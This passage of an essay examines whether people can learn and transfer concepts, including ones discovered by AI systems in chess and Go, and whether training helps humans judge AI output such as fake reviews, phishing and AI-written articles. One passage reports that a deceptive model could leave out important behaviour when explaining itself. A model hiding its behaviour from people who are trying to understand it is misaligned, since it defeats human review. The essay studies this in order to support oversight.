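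People's existing beliefs can also affect their predictions. In Byun's *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* (1995), people tended to rely on prior knowledge when predicting outside the trained range, even when they had learned the relationship within it very well. Similarly, a reviewer could judge familiar plans by a concept learned in a course and unusual ones by older intuitions, without noticing the switch.

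All of this concerns simple curves. Plans have no single scale on which to mark the trained range, which if anything makes the problem harder to manage. A student who sees an amount of 99 can tell it is far from the training examples, but a plan can look ordinary and still differ from every example in the way that matters.

### Which limits better examples can remove

A teacher who knows which cases a concept covers can correct a narrow set of examples with just a few more. Adding 35 to the set of 25, 75 and 100 rules out "multiples of 25", however strongly the other three supported it. In the arousal experiment, a few practice trials near 0 and 100 would probably have improved the extreme predictions more than any number of extra trials in the middle. Examples with different surface features can show that those features are irrelevant, and negative examples just outside a concept can show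 where it stops.

But somebody has to know the right answers for those cases. If nobody knows whether a new kind of plan is safe, nobody can provide reliable examples of it, and people have to extrapolate from plans whose results they know. A teacher also has to notice that examples are missing before adding them. A teacher who knows the concept only through a limited set of cases is especially likely to overlook the gap, because a test built from those cases would have the same gap as the lesson.

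Examples also can't make a learner choose a concept that has not occurred to them. The size principle only shifts belief among possibilities the learner already has in mind. Someone who has thought only of "multiples of 25" and "multiples of 5" will realise when they see 36 that both are wrong, but they must still think of another rule. Shafto and colleagues note that their experiments used simple concepts and that future work should include cases where learners meet new concepts. If people have no words for a concept and have never used it, the teacher may first have to help them see the relevant pattern, for instance by explaining it or breaking it into familiar parts. Even then, they may fail to notice that the concept applies to a new case.

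## Teaching people concepts discovered by machines

Some AI systems play games so much better than people that they may rely on concepts nobody has named or taught. Such a concept is harder to teach than regression to the mean, because no human teacher knows where it applies and learners have probably never used it. Researchers have tried to teach people concepts discovered by machines in chess and in a laboratory game, and Go professionals have had ten years to learn from AI programs on their own. Games suit this research because a strong program can give a good answer for almost any position.

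### From AlphaZero's network to chess puzzles

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for concepts that people might lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

One layer of the network describes each position with 16,384 numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, called a concept vector. A position's score on the concept is then

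concept score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

where each *z* is one of the network's numbers and each *v* is its weight.

They found the weights using the search AlphaZero runs before each move, which explores many possible continuations and chooses one. They looked for weights that scored positions in the chosen continuation higher than those in rejected continuations (or lower, if the plan worked by avoiding something). They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero. Suppose the network used only three numbers, and two positions in the chosen continuation were (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 2), while their counterparts in a rejected one were (3, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) separate them, giving the chosen positions scores of 5 and 6 and the rejected ones scores of 1 and 2.

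With thousands of numbers and few comparisons, some set of weights will often fit by chance, so the researchers filtered the results in two ways. The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. This student rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

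The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

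A concept can pass the novelty filter even if people already know it. The filter compares AlphaZero's internal representations of two sets of games, so it may count an idea as new when players know it but it seldom comes up in human games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that one of the moves they discuss, a bishop move that provokes a pawn weakness, is familiar from human play. They think the new part is how AlphaZero combines it with a later queen sacrifice.

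### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues report percentages and the total number of puzzles across the three phases, which was 36 for three players and 48 for the fourth. That works out to 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, and with those counts every published percentage matches a whole number of puzzles.

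| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

Together the players improved by 21 percentage points. If we treat the puzzles as independent, the uncertainty range is about 3 to 39 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and only the first player's gain would be surprising by itself.

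The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because there was no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues say difficulty may have varied, and they could have controlled for this by giving half the players the two sets of puzzles in the opposite order. The players may also have learned what kind of answer the study rewarded. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero plays a quiet move elsewhere instead of the obvious capture, a grandmaster could start looking for quiet moves without having learned any particular concept.

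A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts. The researchers made nearly this comparison with the student network and found that some of its improvement was general, but they did not make it with people.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good standard, but another move might be almost as good. Grandmasters also choose moves for practical reasons, such as simplifying a position to make it less risky. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They may have learned to see the idea without being persuaded by it. The score could also overstate what a player had learned. One player found the right first move in a puzzle but missed the manoeuvre that followed in AlphaZero's line.

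One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that combines improving your own pieces with restricting your opponent's. In one puzzle on this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

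Another concept involved playing for space when behind in material. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected a quiet pawn advance because the opponent could then keep the extra material. Grandmasters have strong habits about material and king safety, and four examples may be too few to overcome them.

Every test puzzle used a concept the grandmaster had just studied. The grandmasters never had to decide whether a new position called for the concept, and they saw no similar positions in which the ordinary move would have been better. A grandmaster who applied the concept everywhere would not have scored any lower. The test therefore measured near transfer, to new positions in the same game and format.

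The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the study as a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it plausible that very strong players can learn something from a machine's examples, but it can't show how much they learned or whether they learned the intended concept.

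### A strategy passed on by ordinary players

A much larger experiment did have a control group. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on small networks of linked nodes. Players made ten moves, and each link they followed won or lost them points. Players who took the best reward available at each move usually reached links worth 200 points, for a total of at most 2,000. Players who first accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400, for a total of at most 2,650 (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

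The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, small neural networks that had discovered the strategy in about five minutes of training. The other 15 groups had only people. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them and then tried each network themselves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

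Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed groups, 90% of the people who could learn from a machine chose to. In nine of the 15 mixed groups, some people in each of the four later generations used the strategy, although only the first of those generations had seen a machine play. In the other six, it spread to people but later died out.

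The mixed groups' average advantage over the human-only groups shrank from about 405 points per network in the first generation after the machines to about 229 in the last. Between 30% and 50% of people in the mixed groups mentioned accepting losses when they wrote down their strategy. The researchers did not pass these descriptions on, so people learned the strategy by watching and imitating.

This is good evidence that a concept found by a machine can spread among ordinary people, because Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and both kinds of group could copy their best players. Nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a route would not have helped.

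All the networks came from one generator, however, and the researchers had removed the 9% or so in which a greedy strategy beat a simple rule of taking losses first. People therefore never saw a case in which accepting losses was a mistake. Shortening the game to six moves would create one, because the strategy would earn at most 3 × 400 − 150, or 1,050 points, while six links worth 200 points each would earn 1,200. Someone who understood why the strategy works would then stop using it, unlike someone who had learned only to "take the losses first".

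The strategy was also unusually easy to teach. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. The researchers chose one of intermediate complexity, which a person can state in one sentence. Many of a machine's concepts may not fit into a sentence. Players could also see which demonstrators had scored best. In a computer simulation of the experiment, machines stopped helping when learners picked someone to copy at random.

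### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Outside experiments, Go is the best test of whether experts learn from machines. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began to train with similar programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better moves and more often made moves that nobody had played in that position before.

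Players could have improved partly by memorising the programs' favourite openings. If they also improved at moves they couldn't have memorised, such as replies to an opponent who has left the usual sequence, they probably learned something more general. The study also only compares play before and after 2016, and other things changed over that time, including how players prepared and shared games.

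*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) makes the timing less clear. The researchers measured how entangled the fights on a Go board are, which they call strategic tension. They used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which parts of the board changed together. They linked two groups of stones, or a group and a contested area, if the two depended on each other, but never linked two contested areas. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting network.

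The tension rises when many fights depend on one another. If four groups form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. If each group is linked to the other three at that strength, the tension is 3, because a move that affects one group then affects all the others.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were still much weaker than professionals, who probably had little reason to copy them. The peak after 2016 fits the idea that AI changed how people play, but the earlier rise suggests that human play was already moving in that direction for other reasons.

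Higher tension also doesn't always mean better play. Among amateurs, beginners have by far the most tension, because they get into many small fights, and it falls as players improve. Cerioli and colleagues argue that professionals' tension is different because it involves coordination across the whole board. However, modern professionals haven't adopted some simple habits that distinguish computer play. For example, they play slightly closer to the previous move than earlier professionals did, while the programs in computer tournaments play farther away. So if professionals learned from machines, they didn't just copy where the machines play.

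Professionals still make more mistakes than programs later in the game. The researchers counted a move as an error if KataGo estimated that it lost at least three points, and they looked only at games that were still close. Since 2016, professionals have made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rises to between 5% and 10% around moves 80 to 150 and approaches 15% around moves 170 to 190. The programs' rate stays near 2% throughout.

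Errors may rise during a game because of growing complexity, fatigue or time pressure. If strategic tension is a good measure of complexity, then complexity can't be the whole explanation, because tension peaks before about move 100 and then falls, while errors keep rising. Players may make few errors in the opening partly because they can study it with a program beforehand. By move 150 they are in a position nobody has seen, and have to rely on the general understanding they have gained.

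### Explanations that fit only their examples

Go professionals mostly had to work out for themselves why a program preferred a move. Language models can now write an explanation for any position, but a reader needs to know whether that explanation would hold in other positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, devised a way to test this without relying on anyone's opinion.

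The researchers took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and a weaker move lost it. The chess program Stockfish then played on from each move, producing positive boards, where the advantage remained, and negative boards, which followed the weaker move. The researchers gave a language model four boards of each kind and asked it to identify what distinguished them. It wrote each answer as a short computer function that could check any board for the pattern.

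The researchers tested each function on 24 boards the model had not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. To make a nearby negative, they followed a good continuation for a while and then had the stronger side make a mistake that lost the advantage. Each function's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

One function checked whether Black had a pawn on a particular square. That was true of the positives and false of the negatives, but also true of the nearby negatives, so the pawn wasn't what gave White the advantage. A function that got all eight positives, seven of the eight negatives and none of the nearby negatives right would score zero, even though it was correct on 15 of 24 boards, or 63%.

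When Press and Golubev simply asked the models for explanations, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average, and the best of the eight models scored 17.3%. In one case, Fable 5 proposed that the white queen was on one particular square and the black queen on another. This explanation fitted the examples the model had seen but was also true of every nearby negative.

The researchers' own method, BinProp, tests ideas on many more positions before using any of them. A language model proposes a pattern, and a computer checks how often it occurs in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The method keeps patterns that are more common in winning positions and don't overlap too much with those already kept. After 100 rounds, it explains a move by choosing the kept patterns that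 fit it best. Fable 5's average score rose to 29.6%, and all eight models improved.

The 29.6% is a large improvement but still a poor result, since tossing a coin for each board would average about 35% by getting roughly half of each group right. Real patterns can do worse than a coin because boards from the same game are alike, so a bad pattern is often wrong about a whole group at once. Good patterns often existed, but the method could not reliably select them. Picking the best one for each position from all eight models, with the answers known, would raise the average to 66%.

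Experts could not reliably pick the higher-scoring explanations either. Fifteen titled chess players compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 61% of 232 choices (error range 50% to 72%). When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Each question showed just two positions, so an explanation that would fail on other positions could still look convincing. A person who approves a machine's explanation after reading it alongside its own examples faces much the same problem.

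Press and Golubev tested explanations without having anyone use them to choose a move, but the same kind of test would work on people. If the grandmasters' final puzzles had included nearby negatives (similar positions where the idea doesn't apply), the results would have shown whether the players had learned when AlphaZero's ideas apply or only that the study favoured unusual moves.

### Predicting the machine's concept on new cases

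*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), by Hewitt, three colleagues and Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, proposes a more direct test of whether a person has learned a machine's concept. They argue that language models should teach people about the models themselves in conversation. The model would track what the learner knows, suggest what to explore next and set exercises for the gaps. A chess version could detect that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and choose puzzles that train positional play.

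To test the learner, a researcher treats the concept as a function that gives an answer for every case:

*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the machine's input, *y* is its output, and *c* is the value of the concept, such as whether the machine would classify *y* as a good response to *x*. The learner predicts *c* for a new case, and the researcher compares the prediction with the machine's actual value. When nobody can obtain that value, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a task instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

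The grandmaster study tested players on their choice of move, which depends on general chess skill as well as on the concept. AlphaZero's concept vectors would also have allowed a direct test, in which players saw two continuations from a new position and judged which one scored higher on the concept. A player who understood the concept but disagreed with AlphaZero about the move would have received full credit on that test.

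If a concept is present in 10 of a test's 100 cases, someone who always says it is absent will be right 90% of the time. The test therefore needs either a balanced set of cases, including some without the concept that closely resemble those with it, or a score that counts false alarms as well as correct detections.

This measures agreement with the machine, not whether the machine is right. Someone who can predict perfectly which responses a model will rate as good can also predict its mistakes, and might come to share them. The method also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that teaching by conversation may not be the right tool when a model is deceptive, because the model could leave out important behaviour. They think examining the model's internal workings may suit high-stakes safety applications better. They also point out that models often lack accurate information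 about why they behave as they do, so even an honest model can explain itself badly.

### Concepts outside the machine's training

A person who faithfully learns a concept from a machine also inherits the concept's limits. In a study by DeLosh and colleagues, students' answers drifted away from the correct ones outside the range they had practised on, and a machine's concepts might fail in a similar way.

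*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The study uses Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The rules and most strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. The network is rated about 2,750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960.

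The researchers tested how well they could detect six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal numbers. They labelled 240 Chess960 positions with experts' help and used concept vectors similar to those in the AlphaZero study. The table shows how often the vectors correctly classified a concept as present or absent.

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
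|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83% | 77% | 74% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 85% | 76% | 69% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% | 76% |

Accuracy fell for every concept when the test switched to Chess960, by about 8 percentage points on average. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% across all their methods, but only four of their 18 comparisons show a fall of 10 points or more, and none reaches 20.

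The paper concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. That could be true, but vectors trained on Chess960 did no better on average. If the only problem were that the vectors had learned what ordinary chess positions look like, training on Chess960 should have fixed it. The concepts may be harder to detect in these positions, or 240 positions may be too few to train on.

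The human concepts were also harder to detect in the network's later layers, which are closer to its choice of move. Accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% in the fifteenth of 18. By that point the network may be using concepts less like ours, which would make them harder to teach, or it may be storing the human concepts in a form too complicated for a simple formula to detect.

All six concepts came from people, so the study can't show whether concepts discovered by a machine would still work in a new setting. The collapse in the network's play is more worrying for a learner, because it shows that a machine that is an excellent guide in one setting can be a poor one in another that looks similar. AlphaZero searches ahead and might adapt better, though Schut and colleagues cite work suggesting that small, deliberate changes to a position can cause it to make mistakes. A direct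 test would use AlphaZero's concept vectors to choose between plans in Chess960 positions, then use a different strong program to evaluate the results.

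## Training people to judge the output of AI systems

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves then had to choose their own moves. A reviewer instead has to decide whether something they are given is sound. Researchers have tested training for this kind of judgment using fake hotel reviews, AI predictions and phishing emails.

In the usual study design, people study selected cases, guess the answer to each, learn whether they were right and why, and then judge new cases. Researchers often draw the old and new cases at random from one dataset, so someone who has merely learned the quirks of that dataset will do well. If people can still see explanations or notes while judging the new cases, a good score may only mean that they can follow them.

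### A model's cues for fake hotel reviews

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by people paid to imagine a stay. A simple statistical model told them apart with 86% accuracy. One of its cues for a fake was the word "Chicago", because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

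The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to one of five short tutorials or to no training. Some tutorials gave written rules, for example that genuine reviews say more about physical details such as the bathroom. Others showed ten reviews and had the learner guess whether each was fake or genuine. After each guess, the learner saw the right answer, with the words that mattered most to the model highlighted in red (fake) or green (genuine).

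Trained people judged about 60% of 20 new reviews correctly with no help on screen, where guessing would give 50%. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Ten carefully selected examples worked no better than ten random ones. In a second experiment, everyone took a tutorial and some people also saw the coloured words during the test. Those who saw the words got about 70% right, still well below the model's accuracy.

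The modest result may reflect how people learned. In a pilot study, seven of the 12 students who had studied examples simply memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted particular words. The test also closely resembled the training, since both used reviews of the same 20 hotels. Lai and colleagues point out that a review of a New York hotel might mention "Chicago" as a specific point of comparison. Someone who had memorised the word as a sign of a fake review would then be misled.

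### When to rely on a model

A reviewer could also learn where an AI system tends to go wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. It was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Participants worked through nine examples that an algorithm had chosen to cover these strengths and weaknesses, and wrote down a lesson from each. They then took 15 test questions with their notes on screen. For each question, they could answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first.

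The 50 people who had this training averaged 58.2 on a 100-point scale of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and 50 untrained people averaged 57.6. The comparison is slightly biased against the training, because the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only half of the trained people wrote down the right lessons, such as that the AI was bad at questions about soccer. That half averaged 62.8, while the other half averaged 53.5. The gap doesn't measure how much the lessons helped, because careful people may both take better notes and answer more questions correctly. In a third group, which studied examples chosen by another method and saw no contrasting cases, only 14 of 50 people drew the right lessons.

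Mozannar and colleagues also compared topics that had appeared in the training with topics that had not. Training made no clear difference to overall scores on either. However, participants had little to transfer, because the researchers had chosen at random which topics the AI would get wrong. Knowing that it failed at soccer did not help participants predict whether it would fail at politics. A test of transfer would need an AI whose weaknesses follow a pattern, as those of real systems may.

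Half the learners had failed to work out the lesson themselves, so the next version stated it directly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to look for groups of cases in which people trusted the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words and refined the description using similar cases outside the group. Learning these rules improved accuracy by 5.2% when people used an AI to spot traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect on multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test. Showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without any training, made their answers to those questions worse.

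### From one AI's predictions to another's

In *Transferable XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked more directly whether understanding one AI system helps with a related one. In their first experiment, 400 people learned to predict an AI's output on two related tasks. Some worked on a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease, and others on the levels of two sizes of particle in polluted air.

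The explanations approximated each AI prediction with a weighted sum:

prediction ≈ average + w₁ × (value₁ − average₁) + w₂ × (value₂ − average₂) + …

Here each *w* is the weight of one factor, such as age. To explain the second task, the researchers multiplied each weight by a number:

new weight = scale × old weight

Most scales were close to 1, so people had to remember only the exceptions. In Wang and colleagues' example, age matters 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. If being ten years older than average added 5 points to a patient's diabetes risk, it would add 8 points to their heart disease risk.

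Everyone saw explanations for the first task. For the second, one group saw no explanation, another saw the first task's weights again, a third saw a separate set of weights, and a fourth saw the first task's weights with the scales. Each person judged 20 cases from the two tasks in mixed order. They predicted the output with the weights hidden, revised their prediction with the explanation visible, and then saw the answer.

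People who saw the scales made the most accurate predictions on the second task and were best at saying afterwards how much each factor's importance had changed. People with no explanation of the second task did worst. Interviews in a smaller study suggest this was because some of them had applied the first task's weights to it unchanged. Knowledge of one AI system can evidently mislead people about a second when they have to work out the relation between the two themselves.

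A second experiment, with 222 people, kept the prediction the same but changed the information used to make it, for example by replacing body mass index and blood pressure with height and weight. The explanation now needed a grid of numbers, and it helped less. For health risks, it improved people's predictions for the second system no more than a separate set of weights did.

These results show that a teacher who knows how two tasks are related can make the second easier to learn. They are weaker evidence that people will transfer what they know without help. The main analysis combines predictions made with and without the explanation on screen, and no participant was tested on a third task without an explanation. Both tasks also used the same data, and Wang and colleagues do not expect the method to work between fields as different as house prices and medical diagnosis.

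As in the test Kim and colleagues proposed, a high score meant agreeing with the AI, whether or not it was right. In the diabetes example, the weight for blood sugar changes sign, so higher blood sugar lowers the predicted risk of heart disease, although doctors generally consider high blood sugar a risk factor.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Practising alongside an accurate AI may prevent learning. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and that they check less when they trust the AI. For example, an AI might report that a trial in trained athletes is not enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise. A learner can copy that verdict without reading about the trial. But to answer which change to the trial would make the claim acceptable, the learner has to notice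 who took part.

In Trattner's model, trust changes with experience:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (k + verdicts seen)

The number *k* is the number of verdicts that carry as much weight as the original statement. Suppose learners hear that an AI is right 70% of the time, and *k* is 10. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, they will think it is right (7 + 20) / 30, or 90%, of the time. A warning that an AI makes mistakes therefore loses its effect if learners never see a mistake.

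Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, but some experiments are consistent with it. Trattner cites one by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people learned about the nutrients in meals from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. People who made their own decision and then saw a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a related experiment with 300 people, who made judgments before and after seeing an AI's output. A third saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI, a third saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no classifications. As the title indicates, the badly calibrated AI improved people's own calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy, so the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best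 one to practise with.

Experts can also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of these errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 5% of an AI's ratings were wrong, only about 19% of the experts' objections would concern real errors. The experts changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A test that measures only whether reviewers agree with an AI could therefore miss whether the errors they notice affect their decisions.

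### Phishing emails at a health system

Phishing training is tested much more realistically than the training in most of these experiments. A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employees received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, and the trial used ten different messages in all. If they clicked, employees in the four training groups saw a lesson, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while the control group saw an ordinary error page. The employees knew that such tests took place but not when, and they had no help on screen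 when the next email arrived.

Trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The message itself mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, compared with 31% for a message about vacation policy. On the vacation message, the control group's rate was 31.0% and the four trained groups averaged 30.8%.

The programme had little effect in the trial, but this is weaker evidence about the lessons themselves, because few people took them. Over half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. The nearly 16,000 people in the training groups completed about 3,700 lessons in total, so at least three quarters of them never finished one.

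In the groups assigned interactive lessons, people who had completed one had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who had not. Completing a page of static advice was not associated with a similar reduction. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught something, because if diligent employees were simply more likely to finish training and less likely to click, the same difference should have appeared with the static advice. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing the static page required only clicking a button at the end, so the people who finished the interactive lessons may have been more diligent.

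The trial also recorded only clicks on fake phishing emails, so even a large effect might have reflected general caution, as it might have with the racing team.

### People who recognise AI-written articles

Some people have become very good at a similar task without taking a course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. Five people who often used language models for writing identified 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%.

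These five then judged four more sets of 60 articles, half of them AI-written. They had no help and never learned which answers were right. The averages below are calculated from their individual results.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught, average | Human articles wrongly flagged, average | AI articles caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
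| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-Pro, told to hide the signs of AI | 74% | 7% | 100% |

OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, so none of the five had seen writing from a model like it. Four did about as well as before. The fifth, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, fell from 87% on the first set to 17% on the o1-Pro set, and then to zero on the last set. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude set as AI-generated, but none in the first set. Both had learned through practice to use cues that worked for the models they knew.

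These failures don't show up in the majority vote because the five experts looked for different things, including stock phrases, unnatural quotations and the flow of an article. For the last set of articles, Russell and colleagues collected the experts' lists of clues and instructed o1-Pro to avoid them. The majority vote was still right every time. When GPT-4o was given the same clues to help it detect these articles, it caught at most 3% of them. The lists seem to have left out much of what the experts could see, although a person might have used them better than GPT-4o did.

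### Why one group did so much better

The frequent users had far more practice than the hospital staff, and probably more feedback. They received no feedback during the study, but people who write with a language model know which passages it produced, so their ordinary work had given them many examples with known answers. A hospital employee received at most eight test emails and saw a lesson only after clicking on one.

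The freelancers also knew they were looking for AI-written text, and they had to explain every answer. But attention and motivation can't explain why the frequent users beat the other freelancers, because both groups did the same task under the same conditions. Practice is a better explanation, though the researchers did not assign it at random, and people who write for a living may also read more closely.

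With phishing, people may find it harder to notice that an email needs judging than to judge it. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which training made volunteers better at sorting phishing emails from genuine ones, but those volunteers knew what they were looking for and often spent several minutes on the training. In a field study by Lain and colleagues, people who had phishing training did no better than people who had only received emails about the consequences of clicking. Both findings fit the idea that much of the benefit of training comes from being reminded, just as a hint helped people use the fortress story.

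The cues also differ. An AI-written article may contain dozens of small signs, so a reader can miss several and still identify it. A phishing message about vacation policy can read almost exactly like a real one, so employees may have to check the sender or the link, which takes time and may not occur to them.

The signs people use to recognize AI writing may disappear as models improve. Every AI article in Russell and colleagues' study came from a model released in 2024, so its detection rates may not hold for today's models. No known study from 2026 has trained reviewers on one generation of models and then tested them, without help, on the next. The o1-Pro articles are the closest to such a test, and one of the five experts failed it after showing no trouble on the earlier sets.

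## Whether taught concepts would carry over to an unfamiliar AI plan

People who learn to spot AI-written articles apply that skill to other articles. But someone who reviews AI plans may learn a concept in one field and need it in another, as in the following hypothetical case.

Suppose a reviewer takes a course on the "hidden single point of failure", meaning one component that several seemingly independent parts depend on. The course uses 20 curated plans for power grids. In one of them, a hospital has two supply lines, but the same computer controls both. Three months later, the reviewer must approve or reject an AI system's 60-page plan to reorganise a country's vaccine supply. The plan replaces a national warehouse with three regional depots, each with its own supplier, refrigerators and trucks. According to an appendix, one online service will check the temperature records of every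 batch before clinics may use it. If that service stops, no clinic in the country can use new doses.

Suppose each depot has a 5% chance of shutting down in a month. If the depots were independent, all three would shut down together in one month in 8,000 (0.05³). But if the release service has a 2% chance of failing each month, the whole country loses its supply in about one month in 50, or roughly 160 times as often.

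### From power grids to vaccines

On the dimensions of transfer in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, the vaccine plan is far from the course in subject matter, format (a long document instead of short diagrams) and purpose (a real decision instead of a lesson). It also comes three months after the course, though it may be near in place if the reviewer took the course at the same desk. The course taught a general principle, which should help, but nobody reminds the reviewer to use it, so the demands on memory are high.

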